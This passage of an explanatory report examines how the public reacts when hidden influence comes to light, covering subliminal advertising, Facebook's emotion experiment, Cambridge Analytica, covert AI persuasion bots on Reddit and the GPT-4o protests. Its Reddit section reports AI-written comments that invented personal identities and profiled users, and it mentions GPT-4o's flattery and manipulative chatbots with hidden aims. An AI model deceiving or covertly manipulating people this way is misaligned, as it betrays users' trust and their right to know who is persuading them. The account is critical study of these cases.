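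Vicary made this sound like careful science. Rogers (1992) describes a news release in which Vicary claimed to have tested the messages on 45,699 people, on alternate nights. But he was also launching a company to sell the technique, and he refused to release his data or name the cinema, according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* That article reports that he said the flashes could only remind people of something they already wanted, whereas Rogers reports that he claimed they could make people buy something they didn't want.

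Newspapers and magazines published furious editorials about subliminal advertising, and members of Congress drafted laws. The editor of the *Saturday Review* accused advertisers of trying to break into the most private parts of the mind. Britain, Australia and the American broadcasters' association banned the practice without waiting for evidence that it worked.

In January 1958, Vicary agreed to a public test on Canadian television. The broadcaster flashed the words "telephone now" 352 times during a half-hour show, and telephone calls did not noticeably rise. Thousands of viewers wrote in to report strange urges, such as to fetch a beer, go to the bathroom or change the channel, but none of them guessed the message.

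Psychologists found a similar pattern in 1991, when they gave 237 people music cassettes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-confidence. They deliberately mislabeled half of the cassettes. After five weeks, neither kind had worked, but people who thought they had the memory cassette believed that their memory had improved. Feeling influenced is therefore poor evidence that the influence worked. Even so, people who wrongly believe that somebody has manipulated them can be just as angry as people who are right.

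In 1962, Vicary told the magazine *Advertising Age* that his invention was a "gimmick", which some writers treat as a confession of fraud. Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* quotes another admission from that interview, that he had too little data "to be meaningful". That would also fit a real test that was too small to support his claims.

Scientific American notes that the admission got far less attention than the original announcement. Public anxiety had faded by then, but many people still believed the technique worked. In 1974, Canadian viewers saw an advertisement for a children's game with the words "get it" hidden in four single frames. After another outcry, Canada quickly banned subliminal advertising, although its own public test had found no effect 16 years earlier.

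The bans may still have been sensible. In a more recent laboratory study, researchers flashed an iced tea brand's name at people and then offered them the tea or mineral water. More than 80% of thirsty participants chose the tea, compared with 30% of thirsty participants who had not been shown the name. However, people made the choice immediately, and further work found that the flashes did not influence people who already drank the tea regularly. Nobody had such evidence in 1957, when the public and regulators were reacting to a salesman's description of his own product.

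### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their friends' emotions affected their own. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in a paper in June 2014.

Some people saw fewer posts that contained positive words, and others saw fewer that contained negative ones. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed, depending on the user, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. In control groups, the feed left out a similar number of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

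When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Participants wrote an average of about 180 words each that week, so a person would take five to six weeks to write one fewer positive word. The effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, and the researchers could detect it only because they had so many participants. An average this small does not rule out a stronger effect on a few people, such as those who were already depressed.

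Facebook's emotional contagion study drew a large public reaction. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) cites a *Guardian* poll in which 84% of the readers who responded had lost trust in Facebook and 66% were considering closing their accounts. Hundreds of worried people wrote to one of the study's researchers, many asking whether Facebook had altered their feeds. Facebook and the study's lead author apologised.

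According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the critics had two main objections. Participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms, and nobody outside the project had given it a meaningful ethical review. Cornell University, where the two academics worked, had decided that its review board had no role because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the American rules on research with human subjects. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

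Those concerns came mostly from people who know how research ethics works. Hallinan and colleagues read 2,790 reader comments on 20 news articles to find out what bothered everyone else. Many commenters were less upset about emotions than about learning that Facebook ran experiments at all. One pointed out that this experiment was already two years old and wondered what the company was doing now. Others seem not to have known that the News Feed selected and ordered posts. The paper on the experiment used the word "manipulation" only once, but the word appeared constantly in headlines and comments.

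The commenters rarely discussed benefits. The researchers had wanted to test a worry shared by many of Facebook's critics, that seeing other people's happy posts makes users miserable. The results were evidence against this, but the researchers got little credit for it.

Some people were not angry. Hallinan and colleagues labeled one group of comments "No big deal", and some of these commenters were surprised that others had expected anything else from Facebook. The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), a list of the coverage, includes a *Forbes* column titled "Dear Facebook, Please Experiment On Me". People who comment on news articles are an unusual group, so Hallinan and colleagues' study shows the range of opinions but not how common each one was.

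### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook faced a bigger scandal in 2018 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A researcher had used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends, who had not agreed to take part. He passed data on millions of people to the consultancy's parent company. A former employee told journalists, and the consultancy closed within weeks.

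The company had advertised its ability to predict voters' personalities and exploit them. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, investigated and reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly common ones using widely available technology. Some of the company's staff had doubted that its predictions were accurate. As in Vicary's case, critics had based much of their idea of the company's power on its own sales pitch.

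Nobody has established how many votes the company changed, if any, but people could reasonably object either way that it had taken their data without permission.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, write that the public has become more sensitive to personalised and covert influence since Cambridge Analytica. The researchers who used AI on Reddit a few years later therefore faced a more suspicious public than Facebook had in 2012.

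### The bots on Reddit

The forum r/ChangeMyView has 3.8 million members, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind or seriously challenges their view, they can award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these debates without telling anyone. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

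For each opinion they answered, the researchers had language models write 16 possible replies. Another model compared the replies in a tournament, and the researchers posted the winner after a random delay. They tried three versions of the system. One used only the post. A second also received a language model's guesses about the person who wrote it, including their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. The third used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas for changing someone's mind.

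The bots also made up personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that described being raped as a 15-year-old boy, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the 1,532 comments the moderators released, and 42.9% claimed some identity or personal experience. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so a person had presumably read and approved each story.

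The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The researchers had broken the forum's rules against bots and undisclosed AI, and had not asked permission first. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication of the results.

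Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was sending the university and the researchers formal legal demands, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The same article quotes the model's instructions for guessing users' characteristics, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

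### Was the experiment justified?

The researchers argued that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They said that anyone, including somebody who wanted to manipulate an election, could already use AI to persuade people in this way, and that it was important to know how well it worked. They also said the experiment would not have been possible if the participants had known that an AI was writing to them.

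This argument has some force, because a propagandist would not write to the moderators afterwards, and laboratory experiments can't fully show what happens in a real debate. But it justifies hiding the AI much better than it justifies having the AI pretend to be a rape survivor. The researchers could have told the bots not to claim any personal experience and still learned how persuasive the arguments were.

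The moderators also pointed to an alternative. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were. The moderators did not object, because the test did not involve experimenting on anybody without consent. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Zurich researchers, because a downloaded copy can't show how the person who wrote a post would have replied to the AI. Still, the moderators' response shows that they did not oppose research on persuasion or the use of their members' posts.

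Casey Fiesler, an information scientist who had also worked on the study of reactions to Facebook's experiment, called the Reddit project one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The university at first gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers in 2024 to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

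After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that they first defended the experiment, then issued a "full and deeply felt apology". The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before such studies. It also said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible for it. The researchers have stayed anonymous because they fear reprisals.

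### How persuasive were the bots?

The researchers claim in an unpublished draft that the bots changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters, who succeed about 3% of the time. The Decoder reports success rates of 18% for bots that used personal profiles and 17% for those that used only the post.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the totals. If 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, about 7.7% of them succeeded. But if all three versions of the system did at least three times as well as people, their overall success rate should have been about 9% or higher. The draft must have left out some comments or counted success differently. A rate of 7.7% would still be more than twice the human rate.

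The comparison with people has other weaknesses. Each of the bots' comments was the best of 16 attempts, while ordinary members may write a reply in a minute. A delta also shows only what somebody said at the time, and the change of opinion may not last. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the AI's influence on policy opinions had faded within months. The draft never went through peer review, and nobody outside the project has confirmed its results.

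If the draft's figures are right, the personal profiles raised the success rate by only about one percentage point. This fits other evidence that information about the individual adds little to an AI's persuasiveness. But the profiles were among the things people found most offensive, and the moderators criticised them as invasive. The researchers could have left them out with almost no loss in the bots' performance, and given people one less reason to object.

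### Opinions changed, but did behaviour?

Organisations clearly changed what they did after these disclosures. Broadcasters banned a technique, a consultancy closed and a university tightened its reviews. It is much less clear that ordinary people did anything differently.

The *Guardian* poll asked Facebook users what they were considering, and many people who consider closing an account never do. It also recorded only the views of readers who chose to answer. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a campaign urged people to delete Facebook, but its number of users worldwide continued to grow. This growth shows that the scandal did not cause a general exodus, though many people could still have left, because new users in one country can outnumber those who leave in another.

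It may be unreasonable to expect people to leave Facebook in large numbers after learning of hidden influence. Someone whose relatives organise family gatherings there would give up a lot by leaving, even if she no longer trusts the company. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that people have forgiven it. They might instead post less about themselves or change their privacy settings, which would not show up in a count of accounts.

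People lose much less by leaving a debating forum, so Reddit might be a better place to look for a change in behaviour. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members suspected one another of being bots. One reader of Retraction Watch's article wrote that if AI comments became common, no argument online would persuade them any more. It is unclear whether participation fell. Researchers could test for these effects by comparing the number of posts and deltas before and after April 2025 with the numbers on similar forums.

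In an October 2026 experiment (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*), people's trust in AI in general fell after they had dealt with a manipulative chatbot and learned its true aim. This suggests that distrust can spread beyond the system that caused it.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

People may also object when a company takes away a system that influences them. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5. Some users protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. When OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, users protested again.

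The protesters could easily have known about GPT-4o's flattery, but they were not asking OpenAI to restore the update it had withdrawn. Many preferred the older model's warmer manner, and some had come to think of it as a friend. To them, the harm came from the sudden change.

GPT-4o's users had chosen to talk to it and knew it was an AI, whereas the people on Reddit thought they were arguing with each other. The protests therefore don't show that people are happy to be manipulated in secret. But a company clearly can't rely on its users to object to a system that may be bad for them, since the people it influences most may also be the most attached to it. The protesters may also have been a small minority, as most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users made no public comment.

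### Disclosures that caused little stir

These cases are famous because people were angry, so we can't use them to estimate how often hidden influence makes people angry. Suppose researchers and companies reveal 1,000 hidden experiments, and ten cause outrage. Someone who studied only those ten would conclude that disclosure always causes outrage, when it did so in only 1% of cases.

Nobody knows how many experiments there have been, but they certainly far outnumber the scandals. Kramer and colleagues described theirs as one of the tests that Facebook continually ran on its News Feed. In July 2014, *Forbes* listed ten other experiments Facebook had run on its users. The magazine would have had little need to tell its readers about them if they had caused a similar scandal when they came out.

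Some of the research on groups also involved hidden influence, including the studies of bots in Shirado and Christakis's colouring puzzle and of the automated car on Interstate 24. Neither study seems to have caused much outcry. The players had at least signed up for an experiment, and the influence in both studies was meant to help the people affected.

It is hard to judge how people reacted to Dezfouli and colleagues' three games. More than one website carried Whittle's 2021 article about them, and proto.life used an alarming headline about AI learning to manipulate "you". This coverage shows what editors thought would interest readers, but not much about how readers felt. The study also gave people little reason for outrage, because its participants had been paid to play simple games for pennies.

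Meta's trial of its ad-writing model is more comparable to Facebook's experiment on emotions. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7% in relative terms, while hiding positive posts lowered people's use of positive words by only 2% or 3%. People who saw the ads had not specifically agreed to the trial either. Yet it does not appear to have caused a similar scandal, perhaps because people expect ads, unlike a page of news from their friends, to try to influence them.

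## Why can the reaction be strong?

Expectations may be one reason why Facebook's experiment on emotions caused more anger than Meta's advertising trial, and psychologists have proposed several others. They developed most of these ideas in research on salespeople, airbags and nuclear power, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

### When people feel pushed

The psychologist Jack Brehm argued that people who sense a threat to their freedom want to win it back, an urge he called reactance. According to *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, they may argue back, become aggressive, think less of whoever restricted them, or start to see the options as more or less attractive. How strongly they react depends on how severe the restriction seems, its context and what it means for their future.

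Persuasion can provoke reactance without forbidding anything. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* points out that people value the freedom to hold an opinion, change it, or avoid taking a position. A chatbot that keeps asking an undecided voter which candidate she prefers could therefore annoy her even if it favours neither.

Researchers often measure reactance with questionnaires. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a randomised trial with 4,013 people, used statements such as "The message tried to pressure me" and "The message tried to manipulate me" to measure whether viewers felt a threat to their freedom. It measured the reactance itself with questions about anger and negative thoughts. If people who feel manipulated also score high on threatened freedom, that is partly because agreeing with the statement about manipulation raises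 their score.

Reactance is an imperfect explanation for anger about hidden influence, because people can't resist pressure they don't know about. By the time they learn that a feed has steered them, they have already clicked or voted. They can still be angry and think less of the company, which are both recognised forms of reactance, but it is too late to do the opposite of what the company wanted.

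The theory fits the protests over GPT-4o much better, because OpenAI took away a chatbot that people had been free to use, and they demanded it back.

### When the motive comes to light

People spend their lives learning how others try to persuade them. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argue that consumers use this knowledge to cope with selling attempts and to adjust their opinions of the product and the seller. When someone recognises an action as a sales tactic, the action takes on a new meaning for her, which Friestad and Wright call the "change of meaning".

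Suppose a woman has asked a chatbot for travel advice for two years, and then learns that some hotels paid to appear in its answers. She will probably reconsider the hotel it suggested last week. Because she doesn't know which hotels paid, she may also start to doubt all its suggestions, including those no hotel paid for. A single disclosure can therefore damage trust built over years, even if the payments changed few answers.

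Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested what happens when people see a motive behind something that looked innocent. They used the surprising fact that asking people whether they will do something can make them more likely to do it. The researchers asked marketing students how likely they were to floss their teeth, or to eat fatty food, in the next week. Some students saw only the question. Others saw the name of a sponsor underneath, either a professional body such as the American Dental Association or an invented trade group with something to sell. A week later, 205 students reported what they had done:

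| Who seemed to be asking | Times flossed | Times ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked about it | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| No sponsor named | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Professional body | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Trade group | 1.75 | 3.74 |

The question encouraged healthy habits most when it had no sponsor. Students who thought makers of dental products were asking flossed much less than students who weren't asked, which looks like reactance. But that drop may not be reliable, because it was small enough to be chance when the researchers repeated the experiment. Students who weren't asked also reported flossing only 2.66 times a week in the repeat, compared with 6.41 the first time, so these reports seem to vary a lot for other reasons. For fatty food, the trade group's name cancelled most of the question's effect but did not reverse it.

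Another experiment recorded what 191 students ate. Among those first asked an unrelated question, 83% chose chocolate chip cookies over rice cakes, compared with 37% of those asked a question about fatty food. When the fatty food question came from the "Organic Food Growers of America", 78% chose cookies, so seeing the motive removed nearly all the influence.

This protection disappeared when the students were distracted. Some had to count their blinks while answering the growers' question, and only 40% of them chose cookies. In a small pretest, distracted students picked the sponsor's name from a list about as often as the others, so they had probably noticed it without thinking about what it meant. Someone who talks to a chatbot while cooking dinner might likewise see that an answer is sponsored and follow its advice anyway.

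People can also infer a motive from the options they see. A seller may add an option that is clearly worse than another to make the better one look more attractive. *Social inferences from choice context* (Bogard, Reiff and colleagues, 2024) finds that adding such an option can make people distrustful. A system that learns only from sales could learn to do this without any sign that the seller was losing customers' trust.

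If the change of meaning explains the outrage, people should be angriest when the real motive is furthest from the one they had assumed. This fits both the calm reaction to Meta's advertisements and the anger of Facebook users who hadn't known that the company selected the posts they saw. Reddit is a harder case because the members of r/ChangeMyView had invited others to change their minds. However, they were wrong about who was writing the comments and why.

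### When something meant to help does harm

People buy a car with an airbag because they expect the airbag to save their lives, so it seems especially bad if it kills them. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes an experiment by Jonathan Koehler, a law professor, and Andrew Gershoff, a marketing professor. They asked people to choose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. With one airbag, the driver had a 2% risk of dying in a serious accident. With the other, she had a 1% risk, plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag itself would kill her.

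In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers would die with one airbag and 101 with another, including one killed by the airbag itself. Anyone who only wanted to survive would choose the second airbag. Koehler and Gershoff (2011) gave people similar choices in *Safety First?*. According to The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011), when the choice was between smoke alarms with the same percentages, most participants chose the alarm with the higher total risk, accepting 99 more deaths in every 10,000 fires to avoid the possibility that the alarm itself would cause one.

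Koehler and Gershoff think this preference may be rational. A betrayal may also distress people and damage their trust in other safety products, and a reasonable person might accept slightly more risk to avoid that. By the same reasoning, people might reject a therapy chatbot that helps thousands but persuades one patient to stop taking her medicine, even if its users do better overall than people who get no therapy.

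These experiments suggest that people can feel betrayed by an object with no intentions, such as an airbag, although some researchers think betrayal requires someone to act on purpose. The experiments are a good reason to expect that people could feel betrayed by an AI system even if nobody designed it to mislead them.

The person's or product's role also matters. In another of Koehler and Gershoff's experiments, people saw treason as a greater betrayal when a military officer committed it than when an orchestra conductor did. A chatbot that a company sells as a therapist or friend should therefore cause more anger than a shopping assistant that uses the same trick. Trust also helps explain why some people reacted mildly to Facebook's experiment. Someone who never trusted the company may think it did wrong without feeling betrayed.

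*Safety First?* also reports that several things weaken the reaction. People were more willing to choose the safer product when the possible betrayal was an omission rather than an action, and when they were choosing for somebody else. A chatbot that fails to mention a danger might therefore provoke less anger than one that recommends something dangerous, though the user could suffer the same harm. But people were furious at Facebook even though it only left posts out, so this difference may not carry over to AI.

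### How much people will pay to avoid betrayal

Economists have tried to measure the dislike of betrayal with money. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser in which people could keep $10 or take a risk that would leave them with either $15 or $8. If p is the chance of getting $15, the average result of taking the risk is:

15p + 8(1 − p)

The expected payoff equals $10 when p is 2/7, or about 29%. On average, participants were willing to enter a lottery if p was at least 37%, but they wanted at least 54% when the outcome depended on whether another person was trustworthy. At these thresholds, the expected gain over $10 was $0.59 from the lottery and $1.78 from trusting someone. Participants therefore wanted about $1.19 more to risk being let down by a person than to risk bad luck. A later study only partly replicated this result.

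Aimone, Ball and King-Casas had each of 56 students do both tasks, and the average difference was only about four percentage points instead of 17. But the students varied widely. About 45% demanded better odds from a person than from chance, by 24 points on average, while 32% did the opposite and 23% treated the two alike. Some of this variation may come from careless answers, since each student did each task only once. Still, the results suggest that the same disclosure could enrage some people and leave many others unmoved.

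Dislike of betrayal can also be useful. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) found that groups whose members dislike betrayal cooperate more and earn more. When people could avoid finding out whether a partner had betrayed them, partners betrayed them more often, perhaps because they knew it would no longer hurt anyone's feelings. If that's right, the prospect of public anger may restrain companies that could profit from misleading their users, unless they are confident that nobody will find out.

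### Risks that people didn't choose

Engineers often calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. By this measure, a plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 1,000 people is as risky as a road that kills one person every year. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that most people also consider whether they chose the risk, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar it is and whether it could cause a catastrophe.

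The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to show in the 1970s that two such qualities, dread and uncertainty, explained much of how people judged different hazards. Almost 40 years later, Americans ranked the risks in nearly the same order, though dread mattered more than before.

Hidden influence by AI is unfamiliar, hard to detect and controlled by somebody else, which could make people worry about it even when its effect is small. But most of it doesn't inspire the dread that a nuclear accident does, because the typical harm is an unwanted purchase, such as a fitness tracker, rather than death. If dread matters most, people will probably be more alarmed by a system that could decide an election or drive someone to suicide than by one that only sells them things.

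Kasperson and colleagues use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to show that an accident's consequences can far exceed its direct harm. The radiation probably won't kill anybody, but the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, increased opposition to nuclear power and led to stricter regulation. They attribute this to "social amplification", in which scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on news of a risk, and each can make it sound more or less serious.

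Repetition can also strengthen the reaction, because people are more likely to believe a claim when they hear it several times, particularly from different sources. A reader might have heard Cambridge Analytica's boasts from a former employee, a politician and several newspapers without realising that they all had a single source.

*Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) tested part of this process with invented news stories about a government agency. In two of three experiments, readers thought a risk was greater when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. Readers of an angry article about a chatbot might likewise overestimate how much the chatbot can change people's minds.

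Public concern can also divert experts. In 1984, amid intense worry about food and water, America's Environmental Protection Agency studied a pesticide called EDB. Kasperson and colleagues report that the agency focused on exposure through food and water, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were another important source. Worry about personal profiles could similarly distract researchers from a political chatbot's ability to produce dozens of facts in seconds, which sounds much less sinister but seems to matter more.

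### When people learn they were in an experiment

Companies often run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by showing each to a random group of users. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes a puzzling objection to such tests that Meyer and colleagues named the "A/B illusion". People seem willing to accept either of two policies for everyone, but object to randomly assigning people to one or the other to compare them.

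A clinic could send all its patients a reminder that mentions their families, or one that mentions their health, and few people would complain about either. If the clinic sent each reminder to half its patients to find out which worked better, some might feel treated like laboratory animals. Yet a clinic that guessed would also be choosing what its patients read, and it would not learn whether it had chosen badly.

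The A/B illusion fits the readers who were upset to learn that Facebook ran experiments at all. But Facebook's study is a poor example of a comparison between two harmless options, because many people would object to a company hiding their friends' good news even if it did so to everyone. A dislike of experiments also can't explain why Facebook's other tests caused so little anger. Most users never hear about such tests, and those who do may not mind a comparison of two button colours.

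This objection could be harder to avoid for AI systems that learn from experience. Facebook's experiment lasted a week, but a program that chooses reminders has to keep trying different messages for as long as it learns. It would be accurate to tell patients that the program "personalises" their reminders, but some might be less pleased to hear that it experiments on them every day.

The health communication overview suggests that researchers run sensitive or potentially manipulative tests on a website they control, where they can ask for consent or explain the experiment afterwards. Explaining afterwards works for a study with a clear end, but a commercial system may never stop experimenting, so its users would need an explanation while it was still running.

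### What is particular to AI?

People often tell chatbots things that they would hide from a salesperson. If a company uses somebody's account of her divorce to sell her a holiday, she may object even if she wanted the holiday. Critics of Cambridge Analytica and the Reddit experiment likewise objected to the use of personal details, whether or not it had influenced anyone. An AI system that uses intimate conversations could therefore cause outrage without being especially persuasive.

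It can also be hard for people to tell that someone is trying to persuade them. A shop assistant who praises an expensive coat obviously has something to gain. A chatbot's answer usually looks more like the plain question in the flossing experiment, which encouraged more flossing than the same question with a sponsor's name. People may therefore not react strongly for years, until a journalist or former employee reveals the motive to everyone at once.

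People may also struggle to decide whom to blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one of them made a mistake, people put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. But when both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

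Awad and colleagues warn that the public may under-react when AI malfunctions. If their result applies to chatbots, people might mostly blame a man who followed a chatbot's terrible advice, because he should have known better, and largely excuse the chatbot. That would help a company whose product harms people by encouraging mistakes.

But people can also blame whoever built or used the system. After the Reddit experiment, they were angry with the researchers and the university rather than with the language models. Kasperson and colleagues note that the wider effects of an accident often depend on whether people can blame one of the major participants and whether they think its managers acted fairly. People can easily blame OpenAI when ChatGPT behaves badly, but it would be much harder to decide whom to blame if several companies' systems each nudged public opinion slightly.

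AI may also bother people because it makes their choices seem predictable. In the game with two squares, a program steered people by anticipating what they would choose next. Somebody who learns this may feel less in control of her decisions, even if she lost only a few cents. This is a plausible reason for unease, but none of the experiments described here tested it. People also seem happy to be predictable when a website recommends a film they enjoy, so they might mind only when somebody uses their predictability against them.

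### Why many people don't react

Kasperson and colleagues also apply their theory to weak reactions. In the 1980s, Americans showed little interest in the well-established dangers of smoking, driving without a seat belt and breathing radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. People can't worry about every risk, so they ignore most of them. A social media feed that makes somebody slightly angrier each month resembles radon more than Three Mile Island, because nothing happens on a particular day that would make the news.

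People may also think that manipulation works only on others. Someone who believes this has little reason to complain for herself, though she might support a law to protect people she considers gullible. She could easily be wrong about herself, since most people who talked to a shopping chatbot with a hidden aim still called it helpful.

Even someone who knows that a system influences her may keep using it because it's convenient. If a chatbot saves her an hour a day, she may accept an occasional biased recommendation. Distraction has a similar effect. The students who counted their blinks had the information that usually made people resist, but were too busy to use it.

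Influence towards a goal that people share should provoke less resistance, because it doesn't threaten a choice they want to make. A smoker who is trying to quit may welcome a frightening message that would irritate one who isn't. But a shared goal doesn't always prevent resistance. The players in Koster and colleagues' game wanted to earn money, yet they disliked a planner that made them richer through rules they didn't understand.

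Surveys are an imperfect way to measure how common each reaction is, because people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Williams and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Sherman in which 48% of people predicted they would volunteer three hours for the American Cancer Society if asked. When the request came, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who hadn't been asked for a prediction. People overestimated their willingness to volunteer, and asking them to predict it also made them more likely to agree.

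If researchers polled people on whether they would abandon a manipulative chatbot, many might give the answer that makes them look sensible. The word "manipulative" would also bias their answers. It would be better to describe what a chatbot did, such as recommending a hotel that had paid the chatbot's maker, and ask whether people would want to know. The researchers could then check whether the same people kept using the chatbot.

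### Which explanation fits the known cases?

| Explanation | When people should react strongly | Cases that fit | Cases that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened freedom | They feel pressure or lose an option | The retirement of GPT-4o | Facebook's experiment, in which users felt no pressure |
| Change of meaning | They discover an unexpected motive | Facebook's experiment; the calm over Meta's advertisements | Reddit, where members had asked others to persuade them |
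| Betrayal | Something they trusted works against them | Reddit; Facebook's experiment | Subliminal advertising, since few people trust advertisers to protect them |
| Unchosen risk | The danger is unfamiliar and others control it | Subliminal advertising; Cambridge Analytica | The automated car on Interstate 24, which other drivers hadn't agreed to |
| Dislike of experiments | They learn that somebody has tested them | Facebook's experiment; Reddit | Meta's advertising trial and Facebook's other tests |

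The best predictor of a strong reaction seems to be a large gap between what people thought they were dealing with and what they later discovered, particularly somewhere they felt safe. Moviegoers thought they were only watching a film, and Reddit's members thought they were arguing with one another. Facebook's two experiments are an especially useful comparison because the company didn't ask users for specific consent in either, yet only the one on emotions seems to have shocked many people.

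People also seem to react more strongly when their personal information is used without permission, as the reactions to the Cambridge Analytica and Reddit cases suggest. The size of the effect is a poor predictor of how strongly people react. Lack of consent alone is also a poor predictor, since drivers on Interstate 24 never agreed to follow an automated car and apparently didn't mind.

This ranking is tentative, because with so few cases it's easy to find an explanation that fits after the event. The Reddit experiment combined invented identities, personal profiles, a trusted forum and a secret test, so it can't show which of these caused the anger. Also, far fewer people may have heard about Meta's advertising trial than about its experiment on emotions, and some who didn't hear about the trial might have been angry if they had.

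Much of the psychological evidence also applies only by analogy. Airbags can kill their owners, which most chatbots can't do, and the trust games involved strangers who would never deal with each other again. Awad and colleagues did ask about AI, but their questions concerned fatal car accidents, which are very different from biased advice. The experiments with learned planners and manipulative chatbots are closer, though their participants had agreed to take part in a study.

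Researchers could separate the explanations by describing the same chatbot to several randomly assigned groups and changing one detail for each. One group might read that the chatbot recommended a hotel because the hotel had paid, another that it did so because the company was testing two kinds of recommendation, and a third that it had used the customer's private messages. If all three groups also read that the recommendation had no effect, and the private messages still caused the most anger, that would be good evidence that people object to the intrusion itself.

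## What does disclosure do to trust and to the influence itself?

If people are angriest when something turns out not to be what they thought, companies could avoid some of that anger by telling them the truth beforehand. But disclosures can differ in content and timing. A supermarket could put a notice above its chatbot that reads "This is an AI". It could add that the chatbot will try to sell customers the shop's own brands. Or it could write to customers a year later and admit that the chatbot had been steering them. Each disclosure might weaken the influence, lower people's trust, or both, and the experimental results are quite different for each.

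### What a bot loses when people know

Labelling an AI can have a drawback when its influence is good for people. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 online workers play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. Both players in this game do better if they cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to defect while the other cooperates. The researchers told roughly half the players the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

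The bot used reinforcement learning. It rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection. Overall, people cooperated with bots 46% of the time and with humans 41% of the time. But bots did better than humans only when they passed as human. People cooperated about ten percentage points less when they knew their partner was a bot.

The label itself caused the loss, since people also cooperated less with a human whom the researchers had called a bot. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, regardless of what the partner had done so far. Fifty rounds with a cooperative bot did not remove the prejudice. The bot may have reduced cooperation further by adapting to the prejudice. Its expected payoff started at the level for mutual cooperation and fell when people defected, and the bot then became less likely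 to try for cooperation.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These people behaved much like those who weren't given this advice.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found a similar reaction to ChatGPT. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for the other player, who still received the money. When people knew who was deciding, they treated ChatGPT worse than a human in every game:

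| Game | What the researchers measured | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
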